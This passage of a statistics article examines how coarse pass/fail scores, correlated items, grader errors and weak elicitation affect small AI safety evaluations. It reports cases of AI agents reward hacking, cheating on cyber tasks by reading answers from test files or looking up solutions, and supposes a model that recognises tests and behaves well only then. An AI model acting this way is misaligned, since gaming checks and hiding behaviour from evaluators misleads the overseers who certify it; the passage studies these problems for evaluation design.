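Mid-p and randomized P-values adjust the test without changing the score. An evaluator can instead make the score less coarse by considering which items the model failed as well as how many. A model that fails 1 item of 20 could have failed any of the 20, and a test can rank these 20 outcomes from most to least reassuring rather than treat them alike.

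### Ranking records that share a score

Habiger and Rudra develop this idea with the earlier five-trial example, which tests a success rate of 50% against 80% at the 10% level. Four successes can occur in five different orders. The usual randomized test treats these orders alike, but this is not required, and Habiger and Rudra's version ranks them (1 stands for a success).

| Record | Usual randomized test | Ranked version |
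|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 | Reject | Reject |
| 1 1 1 1 0 | Reject with probability 0.44 | Reject |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | Reject with probability 0.44 | Reject |
| 1 1 0 1 1 | Reject with probability 0.44 | Reject with probability 0.20 |
| 1 0 1 1 1 | Reject with probability 0.44 | Do not reject |
| 1 1 1 0 1 | Reject with probability 0.44 | Do not reject |
| Three or fewer successes | Do not reject | Do not reject |

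Under the null hypothesis, each record has probability 1/32. The usual test rejects the equivalent of 1 + 5 × 0.44 = 3.2 records and the ranked test 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2, so both have a size of 0.10. Both also have a power of 0.508 when the true success rate is 80%, because the five records with four successes are equally likely at that rate too. But the ranked test needs a random draw for only one record instead of five, which reduces the share of experiments decided by a draw from 41% to 8% at the same success rate.

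Habiger and Rudra prove a general result for each kind of p-value. Ranking an exact p-value preserves its guarantee, and the resulting test rejects at least as often as before, whether or not the null hypothesis is true. In the five-trial example, ranking raises the exact test's size from 0.031 to 0.094 and its power from 33% to 49%. A ranked randomized p-value is still uniform under the null hypothesis and has the same power, but less of its variation comes from the random number. A ranked mid-p value is still no more spread out than a uniform number, but it is closer to uniform, which tightens the bounds for combining several of them. The mid-p result and the power result for randomized p-values assume that the original score contains all the information about the rate being tested.

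The same device works for 1 failure in 20. Suppose the evaluator numbers the items from 1 to 20 before the evaluation and treats a single failure as more reassuring the lower its item number. At a true failure rate of 20%, a record with no failures has probability 0.0115, and a record whose only failure is on one particular item has probability 0.0029. The 5% level can therefore include the no-failure record and 13 of the single-failure records, so the evaluator certifies a model with one failure only if that failure is on one of items 1 to 13. This rule needs no random draw. Its size is 4.9% and its power for a model with a true failure rate of 5% is 60%, compared with 1.2% and 36% for the ordinary exact test.

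### Why an arbitrary order adds no evidence

This apparently large gain comes from using the position of the failure as a random number. If all items are equally likely to fail, a single failure is equally likely to fall on any of the 20, whatever the model's failure rate, so its position adds no information about the rate beyond what the total gives. The rule therefore certifies a model that fails item 5 but not one that fails item 17, even though the first is no safer.

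An arbitrary order has practical advantages over a draw, because anyone can reproduce the verdict from the record and a developer cannot draw again. But the evaluator has to fix the order before seeing the results. Someone who numbers the items afterwards can always place the failed item among the first 13, which raises the size to 6.9%. A developer who knows the order in advance can also train the model with particular care on items 14 to 20.

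Because real items differ in difficulty, the 13 favoured items may be the harder ones. A single failure then falls on them more often than 13 times in 20, and the test's size can exceed 5%. Numbering the items at random prevents this and makes the procedure a randomized test whose draw takes place before the evaluation instead of after it.

### Tie-breaks that carry information

Habiger and Rudra note that the order may be arbitrary or may use outside information, such as subject knowledge or a secondary aim of the study. A tie-break that uses outside information can add evidence. For example, two models that each fail one item may differ in how harmful the failing response was. In a capability evaluation, two models that each solve 7 of 20 tasks may differ in how many steps they completed on the other 13.

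Suppose the evaluator uses a written rule to classify each failure as minor or severe, and certifies a model only if it has no failures or a single minor one. If half the failures of a model at the 20% threshold are minor, the size is 0.0115 + 0.5 × 0.0576, or 4.0%. If 90% of a good model's failures are minor, the power at a true failure rate of 5% is 70%, compared with 61% for the best test that uses only the count and a random draw. Severity helps here because the good model's failures are milder. If only half of them were minor, as for the model at the threshold, the power would be 55%.

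The test's size depends on how often an unsafe model's failures are minor, which the evaluator may not know. If all of them were minor, the test would certify a threshold model 6.9% of the time. The size stays within 5% as long as at most 67% of failures are minor, a limit equal to the rejection probability φ. An evaluator can defend such a limit with data from earlier models, or include it in the definition of "unsafe". As with an arbitrary order, the evaluator has to set the rule before the results exist, because someone with a stake in the outcome can usually find some way in which a single failure was mild.

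A comparison of two groups needs no outside data, because the probabilities follow from the null hypothesis. Gurevich and Vovk use Wilcoxon's rank-sum test as an example. It ranks all the measurements from two groups together and adds up the ranks of the first group. An evaluator might use it to compare how long two models take on six separate tasks each. If the models do not differ, all 924 ways of splitting 12 ranks into two groups of six are equally likely. But many splits have the same rank sum, so the p-value can be, for example, 19/924 or 30/924 but nothing in between.

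Gurevich and Vovk separate these splits by keeping the rank sum as the main criterion and breaking ties with a second statistic, which is the sum of the ranks after converting them to a scale based on the normal distribution. The p-values 21/924, 22/924, 24/924, 26/924 and 28/924 then fill part of the gap. The test remains valid because it still counts equally likely splits. At a level of 2.5%, its size rises from 2.1% to 2.4%. At 5%, its size stays the same because the tie-break adds no p-values between 43/924, which was already possible, and the cut-off.

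They then tried a third statistic, also based on the normal distribution, but it added only one new p-value in the range they examined. It was too similar to the second to separate splits that the second had left tied. They suggest using a statistic based on a differently shaped distribution instead. Likewise, in a safety evaluation, a second severity rating from a nearly identical rubric will separate few of the records that the first leaves tied.

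### Running each item several times

Running each item several times seems to give a finer score without new judgements about severity. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a pass on one run and a failure on the next. Five runs of 20 items give 101 possible totals instead of 21.

The gain in precision is much smaller than the gain in possible scores. For n items and k runs of each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

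σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

The between-item variance σ_b² measures how much the chance of failure differs from item to item, and the within-item variance σ_w² measures how much results vary between runs of the same item. More runs per item reduce only the within-item contribution to the score's variance. The within-item correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the total variance that repetition cannot reduce. It is 1 if every run of an item gives the same result, and 0 if every item has the same chance of failure.

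Arawjo measured a median correlation of about 0.75 on real benchmark runs. At a failure rate of 20%, the total variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. With that correlation, 0.12 of the variance is between items and 0.04 is within items.

| Items | Runs of each | Possible scores | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 41 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 101 | 8.0 |
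| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.7 |
| 25 | 1 | 26 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 4.0 |

The 80 extra runs add as much precision as five new items would. An evaluator who treats the 100 results as independent will report a standard error of 4.0 points, half the true figure.

Counting repeated runs of the same items as independent results can invalidate a certification. With 100 independent items and a 20% threshold, an exact test allows up to 13 failures and has a size of 4.7%. But if the 100 results come from five runs of 20 items, a model with a true failure rate of 20% has 13 or fewer failures roughly one time in five. Similarly, if a model fails one item on all five runs and passes everything else, the pooled p-value for 5 failures in 100 is 0.00002, but the model has failed only 1 of 20 distinct items, for which the p-value is 0.069.

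*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 99 programming problems, with 16 models, two prompts and five runs of each combination. The median within-item correlation was 0.74 (range 0.59 to 0.95). On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Intervals that pooled the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

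The models' answers varied relatively little between runs in the setting that produced these figures. Repeating items would be more useful if answers were more random or if more items were of medium difficulty. An agent that takes many steps in a changing environment may well behave less consistently than a model writing a short program, so a safety evaluator should measure the correlation instead of assuming it is 0.75. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs per item are enough for a usable estimate.

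Repeated runs also help more when the claim concerns only the items tested. If an agent must never carry out any of 20 listed commands, for instance, there is no wider population of items, so the first term of the variance disappears. In the example above, the standard error is then 4.5 points with one run and 2.0 with five. The pooled interval is too wide for this purpose because it counts lasting differences between items as random noise.

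Cost can favour repetition too. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

k = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of an item / cost of a run)]

With the variances used here, five runs per item are the best choice when a new item costs about 75 times as much as a run. An item that experts have to write and check could easily cost that much. But the standard error for 20 items can't fall below 7.7 points, however many times each item is run.

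Repeated ratings of the same response by an automated grader have a similar limit, because a grader that misreads a response once will probably misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings by language models on one benchmark. Ten ratings of an item provided as much information as one to two independent ratings.

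### Grading instead of passing or failing

A graded score records more about each response than a pass/fail mark. An evaluator could give 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for partial help with a harmful request and 1 for full help. Grades can show a difference between two models on items where both get the same pass/fail mark. A 4–0 split of the discordant items has an exact p-value of 0.125. If grades show differences on three more items, all in the same direction, the split becomes 7–0 and the p-value falls to 0.016.

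Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, offer a Bayesian method for such scores. The evaluator defines the categories and gives each a weight. For each question, the method counts the runs in each category, adds one imaginary result to every category as a prior, and computes the weighted average. The model's score is the average over all questions, and a second formula gives its uncertainty. Neither formula relies on a normal approximation. In tests with 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, rankings by this score stabilized after fewer runs than rankings by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

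The method suits ranking better than certification. With the standard prior, it ranks models exactly as their plain weighted averages do, but the score itself can be far from the average when there are few runs. For pass/fail results, the prior adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each item. A model that passes all 20 items with one run each therefore has an estimated failure rate of 33%, well above the 20% threshold. With the 80 runs per item that Hariri and colleagues used, the estimate for a perfect record falls to 1.2%. The stated uncertainty also covers only the items in the set. With enough runs it shrinks towards zero even for 20 items, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on new ones.

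A weighted score depends more on the rubric. Three partial failures count for less than one full failure if partial help has a weight of 0.3, but for more if the weight is 0.4. The evaluator also needs a new threshold, because "fails fewer than 20% of items" has no direct equivalent on a weighted scale. Hariri and colleagues scored the same answers under 12 rubrics that rewarded qualities such as formatting, brevity and confidence as well as correctness. The best model came first under all the rubrics they compared, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. They warn that someone could pick a rubric to exaggerate a model's performance, and that their method does not fix a badly specified rubric.

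Some of their categories would be unsuitable for a certificate for another reason. They define an answer as "verbose", for example, if it is longer than about two thirds of the answers in the data, so the same answer could fall into a different category if the evaluators had collected different answers alongside it. A safety rubric needs fixed cut-offs, written down with the weights before the first response comes in.

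Finer grades also leave more room for errors by the grader. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a panel of six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's average grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), although trained human raters found no significant difference (p = 0.47). An earlier check had shown agreement with human ratings that researchers conventionally call "substantial". In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which would reassure most users. With pass/fail marks, the risk fell as agreement improved.

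Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the responses, use those grades to estimate the automated grader's bias, and correct the results. The software requires at least 15 human grades and 50 items in total, so it does not help with a 20-item evaluation. It would be better to have people grade all 20 responses.

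## When is coarseness the main source of error in a real safety evaluation?

For 1 failure in 20, the mid-p correction lowers the p-value from 0.069 to 0.040. This matters only if the evaluation has a threshold to test against and its other errors are smaller than this correction. Published safety results often meet neither condition.

### Counts without thresholds

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI agents try to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,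 2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These scores are as coarse as those in the running example, but they have no p-value because nobody stated a success rate to test them against. AISI judged that the runs support OpenAI's classification of both models as "Critical" for hacking ability, a level that OpenAI defines in words. For example, a model reaches this level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's preliminary position on Astra was that it "cannot rule out" this level, which presumes danger without specifying a number.

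For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is 78% by the exact method and 83% by the mid-p method, and few decisions, if any, would depend on the difference. It matters more that all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the limit describes only how reliably the model breaks into that network. For a claim about hardened company networks in general, AISI has a sample of one network, and 1 success in 1 gives an exact lower limit of 5%.

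Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, scores them on reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks by cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker sets no passing score, and a binomial p-value would not apply even if it did, because an average over scenarios with repeated runs is not a count of independent failures.

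Some published results don't include the number of trials. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models answered each request once, the smallest set consistent with both percentages has 59 requests, with 5 that Astra didn't refuse. The exact 95% upper limit on Astra's failure rate would then be 17%. With 5,000 requests and the same refusal rate, the limit would be about 9%.

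The table sets these results beside two from smaller studies that fixed a rule in advance.

| Result | Score | Threshold | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags by Zhu and Chang's tool | 0 of 20 | 20% | 0.012 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Impossible beams rejected by Opus 5, from Yang and Wang | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20, no rate given | 0.021 at a rate of one half | 0.013 | 1 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | None | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
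| Reward hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8%, average of 25 scenarios | None | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Cyber jailbreaks, Astra | 91.5% refused, no count | None | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Yang and Wang's rule was a cut-off on the score, so calculating its p-value requires assuming a rate at which the model rejects such problems. If the null hypothesis is that the model rejects at least half of them, a cut-off of 6 gives a test of size 5.8%. In both studies φ is 1, so neither correction would have changed the verdict.

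Readers could supply a missing threshold themselves, but the verdict would depend on which one they chose. Khurdi's most capable agent did irreversible damage on 1 of 20 tasks, the same score as in the running example. The exact p-value is 0.069 against a threshold of 20% and 0.046 against 22%. Raising the threshold by two percentage points therefore changes the verdict, as switching to the mid-p value does.

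Choosing the threshold after seeing the result does not in itself break the 5% guarantee. With 1 failure in 20, the exact upper limit is 21.6%, so an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below any threshold higher than that, no matter when the threshold was chosen. But a threshold is supposed to reflect how much risk is acceptable, and one picked to fit the score reflects only the result. Kaur therefore recommends that laboratories register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment.

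### Items that fail together

The binomial formula assumes independent items. Suppose the 20 items come from five templates, four items per template, and a model either passes or fails all four items from a template. A model at the 20% threshold then passes all 20 items with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, instead of 0.012. An evaluator who certifies only models that pass every item would believe the test's size was 1.2% when it was 33%.

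Real families are less extreme. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe partial dependence. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate. The correlation ρ between items in the same family measures how much these rates differ. The table shows results for five families of four items when the overall failure rate is 20%.

| Correlation within families | Probability of a clean sheet | Exact p-value, 1 failure | Mid-p value, 1 failure |
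|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.131 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.218 | 0.162 |

A correlation of only 0.05 raises the mid-p value back to 0.05. At a correlation of 0.1, the exact p-value rises by slightly more than the mid-p correction subtracts.

For a given correlation ρ between items in the same family, larger families increase the variance of the observed pass rate more. The usual measure of this increase is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per family. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent items that would be equally informative. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 100 prompts are about as informative as 29 independent ones.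 Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula, because it is an approximation for variances and usually not a whole number. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem.

Kaur found that none of nine public documents on leading models reported the dependence between results, which a reader would need to make this adjustment. The Claude 2 model card comes closest. It describes correlation in words, noting that in one flagged case about half of the sampled responses to the prompt were affected.

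Public red-teaming competitions show the problem at a much larger scale. Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with 157,308 successes (2.8%). People averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so if they had all made similar numbers of attempts with the same independent chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did. Either a minority made most of the attempts or a minority had most of the skill, and probably both. With so many successes the score is not coarse, but a standard error that treats the 5.7 million attempts as independent would be far too small.

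Runs are also dependent when agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Runs that share a message board or a record of earlier solutions are therefore closer to one observation than to 256 independent ones. An evaluator can prevent this dependence by isolating the runs, which is easier than modelling it afterwards.

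### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose that the items are independent but the grader misses one failure in ten. A model with a true failure rate of 20% then appears to fail 18% of the time. If we repeat the calculation at 18%, 1 observed failure has an exact p-value of 0.102 and a mid-p value of 0.060. The mid-p value is above 0.05, so the missed failures cancel the benefit of the mid-p correction.

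More items make coarseness less important and grader error more so. The table shows the size of the exact test at the 20% threshold.

| Items | Most failures that still certify | Size, perfect grader | Size, grader misses 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 178 | 4.3% | 45% |

With 1,000 items, the test can distinguish a failure rate of 18% from one of 20% fairly well, and the biased grader makes a model at the 20% threshold look like one at 18%. This bias is a larger source of error than the gap between the exact test's size of 4.3% and the nominal 5%. The mid-p test allows one more failure than the exact test and has a size of 5.1%.

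The row for 20 items also gives a reason to keep the exact test. Its size is so far below 5% that a grader could miss 30% of failures before false certificates exceeded the stated rate. With perfect grading, the test could also tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.27 within families of four. The mid-p test uses up this slack. But the slack is not a deliberate safety margin, and it depends on the number of items. With 14 items, the exact test has a size of 4.4%, and a grader who misses 4% of failures pushes it past 5%.

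Graders can also mark good responses as failures. If a grader does this for 5% of good responses, a model with a true failure rate of 5% gets no recorded failures only 13% of the time, instead of 36%. The resulting loss of power is comparable to the loss from coarseness.

A miss rate of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 records individually. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful runs, so a reader relying on them would have expected almost no distortion.

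Of 23 tasks, 41.5% is 9 or 10 and 26.1% is 6. If a capability alarm tests against a solve rate of 20%, 9 passes give an exact p-value of 0.027 and a mid-p value of 0.018, so either method raises the alarm. The 6 genuine solutions give 0.31 and 0.23, so neither method raises it. The audit changes the p-value more than tenfold, whereas the mid-p correction can at most halve it.

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Whether to count such a run as a success, a failure or neither depends on what the evaluation is for, and can't be settled by choosing a different p-value formula.

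Better detection is possible in some settings. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable, and builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This method is reliable for the planted loopholes, but a grader still has to notice when an agent exploits any other.

### Errors that more items cannot reduce

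A p-value concerns the items an evaluator might have drawn from the same source. If that source differs from the situations of concern, the safety claim can be wrong even when the p-value is correct. Kaur states formally that passing every test prompt limits the failure rate on prompts of the tested kind, but doesn't limit the rate in use without some assumption linking the two. Kaur also compared two public test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the queries come from ordinary users, and test prompts written to imitate attackers should differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

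The wording of an item can affect the result more than any statistical choice. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which Astra had to show its ability to play chess against a strong program and could reach a chess engine on the same system. Astra used the engine in 20 of 20 attempts. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in 0 of 5. If the definition made no difference, the chance of all 20 uses falling in the first group would be 1 in 53,130, so five runs are enough to show an effect. It is still unclear whether the original 20 runs show cheating or a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, so their failure rate could be 100% or zero depending on the reader's interpretation.

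Elicitation means drawing out behaviour that a model is capable of, for instance with better prompts or tools. Weak elicitation hides failures, as a grader who misses them does. If an evaluator's prompts provoke only half the failures that a determined user would, a model with a true rate of 20% appears to have a rate of 10%, and the mid-p value for 1 failure rises from 0.040 to 0.257. AISI avoided one form of this problem in the Zero Energy runs by switching off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore reflect what the models can do, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that they do not show how the models perform in public use with safeguards on. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access, and a count of 12 successes in 12 does not remove the effect of that advantage.

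A model that behaves differently when tested is worse still, because a single decision then affects all the items. Suppose that an unsafe model at the 20% threshold recognises the evaluation with probability d and, if it does, passes every item. The probability of a clean sheet on n items is

d + (1 − d) · 0.8ⁿ

With 20 items and d = 0.05, the false-certification rate is 0.061, compared with 0.012 for a model that never recognises a test. As n grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays at d, so adding items cannot bring the rate below d. The exact test on 20 items exceeds its 5% level once d is above about 3.9%. Kaur makes the same point about information: if the model adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, combining more results cannot reveal more than that policy allows. The score cannot be used to estimate d, because a model that conceals its behaviour and a model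 that is safe both pass every item.

### Hierarchical models and official guidance

For small evaluations, AISI proposes going well beyond a corrected p-value with *HiBayES*, a framework for hierarchical Bayesian modelling. Runs are grouped into items and items into subject areas, and the model estimates the variation at each level from the data and a prior. The beta-binomial model behind the table above is a simple case with two levels and a known correlation. AISI argues that hierarchical models suit agent evaluations because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which keeps samples small, and because the usual tests on averaged scores don't account for this nesting.

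In one of its examples, models tested on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, always solved some tasks and never solved others. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one. The exact test, the randomized test and the mid-p value, in the single-count form used in the earlier sections, all assume a binomial distribution.

Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulation. They generated questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, and found that the normal approximation gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small samples even after the standard adjustment for clustering. They favour Bayesian methods here because these extend easily to clustered questions, whereas suitable classical alternatives are harder to find.

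However, a hierarchical model cannot reliably estimate the correlation from 1 failure in 20. That failure falls in one family whatever the correlation is, and it takes at least two failures to see whether they tend to fall together. The prior therefore largely determines the estimate. Earlier models' results on the same items are a better source, and an organisation that tests many models will have them.

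A Bayesian model doesn't make the score less coarse either. An evaluator who certifies when the posterior probability of an unsafe rate is below 5% still has to give every model with 1 failure the same result. In the running example, these models fail under the uniform prior and pass under the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same two sizes as before, 1.2% and 6.9%.

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include reporting confidence intervals and reducing the errors of language-model judges, but do not recommend methods for small samples. Arawjo considers a 2026 work by Keller and colleagues the closest to the small-sample problem. Keller and colleagues cover only pass/fail data, and they remark that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, a category that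 includes exact, randomized and mid-p tests.

Kaur's proposed reporting template covers more than any of these. For each harm, it includes the number of independent trials and what counts as one, the number of harmful results, the correlation within families, and the rate at which the same procedure detects a model known to be unsafe. The last item takes the most resources to measure but is the most useful, because one measurement on such a model captures much of the error from weak elicitation and missed failures. It would not reveal a model that conceals its behaviour better than the known unsafe model does.

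### Where coarseness does dominate

In a small evaluation, the main problem can be too few runs rather than coarse p-values. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network, while the previous version succeeded in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, and the mid-p version gives 0.22. Ten runs per version are too few to establish the improvement by either method, so the comparison needs more runs.

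Coarseness is the main source of error when the items are independent, the grading is reliable, the threshold was fixed in advance, the items are few, and the score lands on the boundary outcome. For 1 failure in 20 items, the first two conditions are demanding. With reliable grading, the mid-p value stays below 0.05 only if the correlation within families of four items is under about 0.05. With independent items, it stays below 0.05 only if the grader misses no more than about 5% of failures. Small amounts of both problems would also cancel the mid-p correction. Whether the items are few enough depends on the size of the rounding. The mid-p test can miss its level by at most half the probability of the boundary outcome. This maximum is 2.9 percentage points with 20 items, 1.7 with 100 and 0.4 with 1,000.

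Tests of software on planted faults can meet all these conditions. Zhu and Chang decided which components in their simulator were faulty, so they knew the correct answer for each, and they counted each component only once. Their data check turned away 1 of 20 components, the same score as in the running example. If the 20% tolerance had also applied to that check, the verdict would have depended on whether they had chosen the exact or the mid-p value beforehand.
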